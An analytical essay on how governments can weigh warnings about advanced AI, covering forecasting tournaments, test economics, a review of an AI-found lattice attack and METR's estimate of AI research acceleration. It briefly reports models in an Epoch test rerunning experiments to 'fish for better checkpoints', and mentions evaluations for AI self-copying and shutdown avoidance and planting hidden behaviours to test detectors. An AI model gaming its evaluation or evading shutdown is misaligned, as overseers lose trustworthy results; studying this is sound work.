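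"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a careful argument against the warnings. They expect AI to become as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Hospitals and power companies are cautious for good reason, so Narayanan and Kapoor think dangerous uses will spread slowly enough for people to respond. They would rely on familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

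They also worry that if governments restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, those companies will hold enormous power and society will have few defenses against an attacker who gets past them. They prefer measures that help whether or not the warnings are right. ARIA's shift toward secure software fits that advice rather well.

AI's results in mathematics don't refute Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in "AI as Normal Technology", because they never denied that methods could improve quickly. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity, since they use it at work without waiting for their employers to reorganize. Alexander and his colleagues also expect AI to speed up AI research, which would require adoption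 only inside the companies that build AI, where the users are experts and nobody needs a regulator's permission.

The argument about research is the stronger of the two. Slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection against something that happens in a laboratory, and the break-in METR investigated took place during a test, not after a product had spread through the economy. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if companies are also slow to install defenses. But the argument about research assumes that AI can take over research and not just speed up parts of it, which remains unproven.

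In November 2025 the two groups agreed in a joint article, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more open about their systems, and that governments should watch for a sudden acceleration of AI research carried out in secret. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the bodies best placed to notice such an acceleration. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), but it has no legal power to make a company show it anything.

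## A procedure for weighing warnings about advanced AI

An official who receives a warning about advanced AI usually has to decide what to do before anyone can know whether it is right. The cases so far suggest six steps:

1. Split the warning into separate claims, each with a date and signs that people could observe.
2. Have each judge write down how likely each claim is, and why.
3. Ask people without a stake to check the claim that matters most to the decision.
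4. Buy the cheapest test that could change the decision.
5. Agree in advance which result will lead to which precaution.
6. Score the judges once the results are in.

No government seems to have taken all six steps with a single warning. The evidence for the steps comes from separate places, and there is little for some of them.

### Finding out where people disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. The participants included experts on the threats and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, and the gap hardly narrowed after months of argument.

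The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. It reports that the worried group predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the skeptics predicted 0.12%. Neither group changed its forecast much, and the full title of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to the "limits" of the method.

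The discussions did show what the two groups disagreed about, which an official would have missed by asking only whether AI was dangerous. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the skeptics' median rose to 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

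The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best one was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between people's views. Observable signs are therefore a weak way to resolve disagreements about 2100, though people may still be able to use them to decide what to do next year.

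The second step, writing down probabilities and reasons, makes mistakes easier to find. The White House's 2016 statement that general AI was at least decades away had no probability attached, so nobody can say exactly how wrong it was. Reasons help even more, because critics can use them to work out what to measure, as they could with the calculation in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. But a number can look more exact than the thinking behind it. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 0.1% and 1%, yet that difference can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

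### A review in two weeks

In November 2026, outside experts checked a surprising AI result quickly and fairly well. An internal Anthropic model had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting lattice cryptography because future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption.

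Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16. On November 30, the day Anthropic published them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released its verdict. CIRG says it has 21 members, mostly from universities, who serve in a personal capacity. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the reviewers could focus on whether the attack threatened the American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

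CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, for now, the attack does not break the lattice cryptography standards. For lattices of a fixed rank (the number of components), the attack takes roughly n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of each component. The standards use n = 256. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which large computers can manage, but it leaves out enormous constants. The group estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Stronger versions add components and keep n the same, so the standards don't grow in the way that favors the attack.

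The group expected someone to improve the attack soon. It still advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It also asked AI companies to publish which systems they had tried and failed to break. If a company reports only its successful attacks, outsiders learn little about what is safe.

Others quickly reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026) wrote for a security firm on December 1, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, that the results do not break lattice cryptography. Two days later, NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said it remained confident in those standards and urged a faster transition.

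The reviewers had some stake in the outcome. A critic of these designs, writing on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), points to a 2012 paper that claimed strong security guarantees for one type of structured lattice. Two of its three authors, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, belong to the review group. They know the subject extremely well, but a serious break would also embarrass them. The group did predict better attacks on the kind of lattice they had helped to promote, which counts in its favor.

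Secrecy caused more trouble. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that during the two weeks of private review, people on social media falsely claimed that RSA, a widely used older system, had been broken. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't say which systems are affected and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has made AI companies shut down cryptography research. Outsiders can't check how serious the danger is or whether the precautions are justified.

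The lattice review was fast partly because the claim was mathematical. Reviewers could read a finished proof and estimate the resources needed to use it. Most warnings about AI depend on experiments and on how people will behave, so they will take longer to check.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does. Consider a danger that has a 5% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 100 units. A precaution costs 8 units and would halve the loss. Taking the precaution immediately would save 2.5 units on average (5% of 50), which is less than it costs.

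Now someone offers a test for 0.5. It detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A real danger sets off the alarm in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of cases.
2. A false alarm occurs in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of cases, which brings the chance of any alarm to 13.5%.
3. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 4/13.5, or about 30%.
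4. The precaution then saves about 14.8 on average, well above its cost of 8.
5. Acting only after an alarm gains 0.04 × 50 − 0.135 × 8 = 0.92. Subtracting the price of the test leaves about 0.4.

The gain depends heavily on who runs the test. People who want the precaution may count doubtful results as alarms, while a company that wants to avoid it may steer the test away from its product's worst behavior. The table shows the effect of either kind of influence.

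| Dangers detected | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Net gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 30% | 12% | −0.5 |
| 40% | 10% | 17% | −0.4 |

The precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is at least 16%. In the second row, the chance after an alarm is below that, so the test can't change the decision and the 0.5 units spent on it are wasted. In the third row, an alarm barely justifies the precaution, and the test misses too many real dangers to repay its cost. In this example, it is therefore worth paying up to about 0.9 units extra for an honest test.

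With AI, nobody knows the true values to put into the calculation. Testers can estimate the false alarm rate by examining systems that everyone agrees are harmless. They can estimate the detection rate by secretly training an unwanted behavior into a model and seeing whether the test finds it. Neither method measures how well the test would catch a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

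Once a result arrives, people who dislike it can usually find reasons why it shouldn't count. Szilard avoided this in 1939 by writing down what should follow from each possible measurement of carbon. DARPA reduces the problem in quantum computing by releasing large sums only after a company has passed the earlier stages. With hafnium, DARPA had no duty to act on unfavorable reviews, and it went ahead despite them.

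An agreement about AI would need to name the test, the result that would trigger a precaution, the precaution itself, and the person who decides whether that result has occurred. It should also say when the precaution ends. Officials tend to keep restrictions that nobody has told them to remove, and developers have more reason to cooperate with a test that could lift a restriction as well as impose one.

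A rule fixed in advance can turn out to measure the wrong thing, as DARPA's speech targets did in the 1970s. Officials should be able to depart from the rule, as long as they publish their reasons.

### Scoring the judges

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts.

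The experts and superforecasters were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters about 0.95. Both scores are very poor, but one question isn't enough to tell which group forecasts better. A careful forecaster who gives 5% to many unlikely events should expect to be badly wrong on about one in twenty.

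The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on the long-term danger. An official therefore can't treat the best 2025 forecasters' estimates for 2100 as settled.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, or a forecast of extinction if it comes true. The tournament dealt with this partly by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages careful thought about the other side's views, but it also rewards agreement and doesn't show whether everyone is wrong. Scoring forecasts of early signs takes longer to impress people but is more reliable.

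### Will AI soon automate AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI could be able to design and build its own successor sooner than most institutions are prepared for. As evidence, it reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic sells the AI that writes the code, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress, so others need to check the claim.

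It contains at least three claims, each of which calls for a different exam.

| Claim | A possible exam |
|---|---|
| AI is making AI research much faster | Models improve at twice their earlier pace, and extra computing power doesn't explain it |
| AI can do the research without people | AI matches a recent human discovery it has never seen |
| Progress then keeps speeding up | The pace keeps rising while computing power stays the same |

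Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against treating the automation of AI research and a runaway acceleration in AI progress as the same thing. AI that replaces researchers will produce a runaway acceleration only if each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. Davidson thinks recent evidence points strongly toward earlier automation but only moderately toward a runaway acceleration.

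The parts of research that AI can't do well also limit how much AI can speed up a whole project. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their usual pace, a project would take 0.5 + 0.005 = 50.5% of the original time, so the overall pace would not quite double. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider such bottlenecks the main uncertainty about how fast AI will progress.

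Forecasters have publicly disagreed about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

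These forecasts are less comparable than they look. Both men could be right if AI matches the best researchers by 2028 without setting off an explosion. Erdil's 20% will be easy to score in January 2029, but Patel's forecast would need a probability and a precise date to be scored the same way.

METR has done the most serious outside check of the first claim. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though the company gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

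The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Even so, the finding surprised people who had written down their expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

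Outsiders can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a fair concern. A government could keep the information confidential and still get the report checked by having a second team read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether it agrees.

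The evidence so far supports the second claim less well. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics chips and asked them to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none of it. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method didn't fully match it.

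Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test, in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World. The graders may have preferred their own approach, but they also complained of bizarre experiments and unsupported conclusions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on more ordinary work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

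These failures are compatible with METR's result, because AI can speed up parts of research without being able to do a whole project. They are also weak evidence about 2028. Suppose an official sees a 20% chance that AI will automate the research within two years. Today's models would probably fail Epoch's test either way, say with 80% probability if AI will automate the research by then and 95% if it won't. The failure would then lower the official's estimate only to about 17%. The test will be much more useful if Epoch repeats it with each generation of models, each time using a discovery too recent for them to have memorized.

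### A threshold nobody can read

Anthropic has already tied precautions to the pace of research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report, but Anthropic has told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

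*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

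When the pace could plausibly have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 leaves the decision to whoever interprets the estimate. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by stating in advance how sure it must be that the threshold has been crossed. For example, it could promise to act once an outside evaluator thinks the pace has more likely than not doubled. This rule would sometimes trigger the precaution too early, and the company should choose the precaution with that in mind.

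### The dispute over perplexity

According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on shared, evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing the next limit, anyone would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

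A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

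Perplexity is easy to measure, and it keeps falling long after exam questions have stopped being hard for models. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

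Anthropic would have to obey the limit, so it has a reason to find fault with it. OpenAI has a reason to favor a measure that suits its own methods. But outsiders can check Kaplan's main point by comparing how models with the same perplexity perform on difficult tasks. Kaplan also helped by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate.

A broader criticism also applies to METR's estimate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. This objection weakens Anthropic's threshold more than OpenAI's proposal, because a statement that progress has doubled needs equal steps, while a limit needs only a measure that puts models in the right order. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities relevant to AI research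 are becoming harder to measure.

Companies will train toward any measure that controls what they may sell. Officials can make this harder by using several measures, keeping some of the test questions secret and replacing them often, as DARPA did with new recordings in its speech contests. No measure will stay reliable for long once billions of dollars depend on it, so the agreement needs a date for choosing a new one.

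### Tests that come too late

Waiting for a test result can use up the time in which a precaution would have worked. In the earlier example, if the delay means the precaution saves only a quarter of the loss, then after an alarm it saves 7.4 on average but costs 8, so the test is worthless even though it is as accurate as before.

Assessments that lag behind the technology are a serious problem with AI. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and a company working at twice its old pace would make about five months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Public tests also lag because companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones outsiders can try. According to Mowshowitz, including internal models helped raise the estimated speedup at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9.

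Officials can prepare for some of this by paying for tests before they need them and keeping testers on call. They can also take cheap precautions immediately. In the example, any precaution that halves the loss is worth taking without a test if it costs less than 2.5. One such precaution might be requiring companies to report when AI takes over a large share of their research, because they already collect most of the data.

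For a more expensive precaution, officials could set a deadline for a company to allow the test, after which the precaution would begin automatically. Companies would then no longer benefit from stalling, but people who favor the precaution would benefit from delaying the test, so somebody else should run it.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probability by cost can give absurd results when the cost is vast. By this method, it is worth $1 million to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would cost a quadrillion dollars. If someone then describes a disaster a thousand times worse, preventing the same chance of it is worth $1 billion, even without new evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises the victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet.

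The simplest rule is to ignore every risk below some probability, but it fails when there are many small risks. With a thousand independent risks of one in 10,000 each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%, yet an official who compared each risk with the cutoff separately could dismiss them all.

It is better to ask for more evidence as the claimed harm grows. If a warning doesn't explain how the harm would happen, officials have no more reason to think a precaution would prevent a disaster than to think it would cause one or prevent an enormous benefit. A mechanism that others can check, as with mirror bacteria, does give them a reason. Officials can also compare warnings, because the same money might do more to reduce a better-understood danger. These rules don't give an exact cutoff, and reasonable people will disagree about how much evidence is enough.

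The main disagreement about AI concerns larger chances than these. Even the skeptics in the 2023 study put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, or about one in 800. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, halving that risk is worth about $6 billion, far more than governments have spent on studying the risk. At the worried group's estimate of 20%, halving it is worth $1 trillion. The two groups could agree to pay for better tests and still disagree about halting development.

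### Who should be able to act alone

The rule behind golden tickets, that one champion is enough, would be dangerous if applied to costly precautions. If any one of 20 officials could halt AI development, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a halt was necessary, the chance of a mistaken halt would be 64%.

Requiring all 20 officials to agree would cause the opposite mistake, missing real dangers. If each had an independent 80% chance of recognizing one, all of them would recognize it only about 1% of the time. In practice, officials talk to each other and share the same information, so neither figure would be so extreme, but each rule would still strongly favor one kind of mistake.

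The procedure allows different rules for different steps. One official could order a test with a limited budget, even if every colleague thought the warning was foolish. A mistake would cost little, and unpopular warnings would be considered. A precaution that costs billions should need much broader agreement, preferably reached before the test so that the people paying for the precaution can't reject the evidence afterwards.
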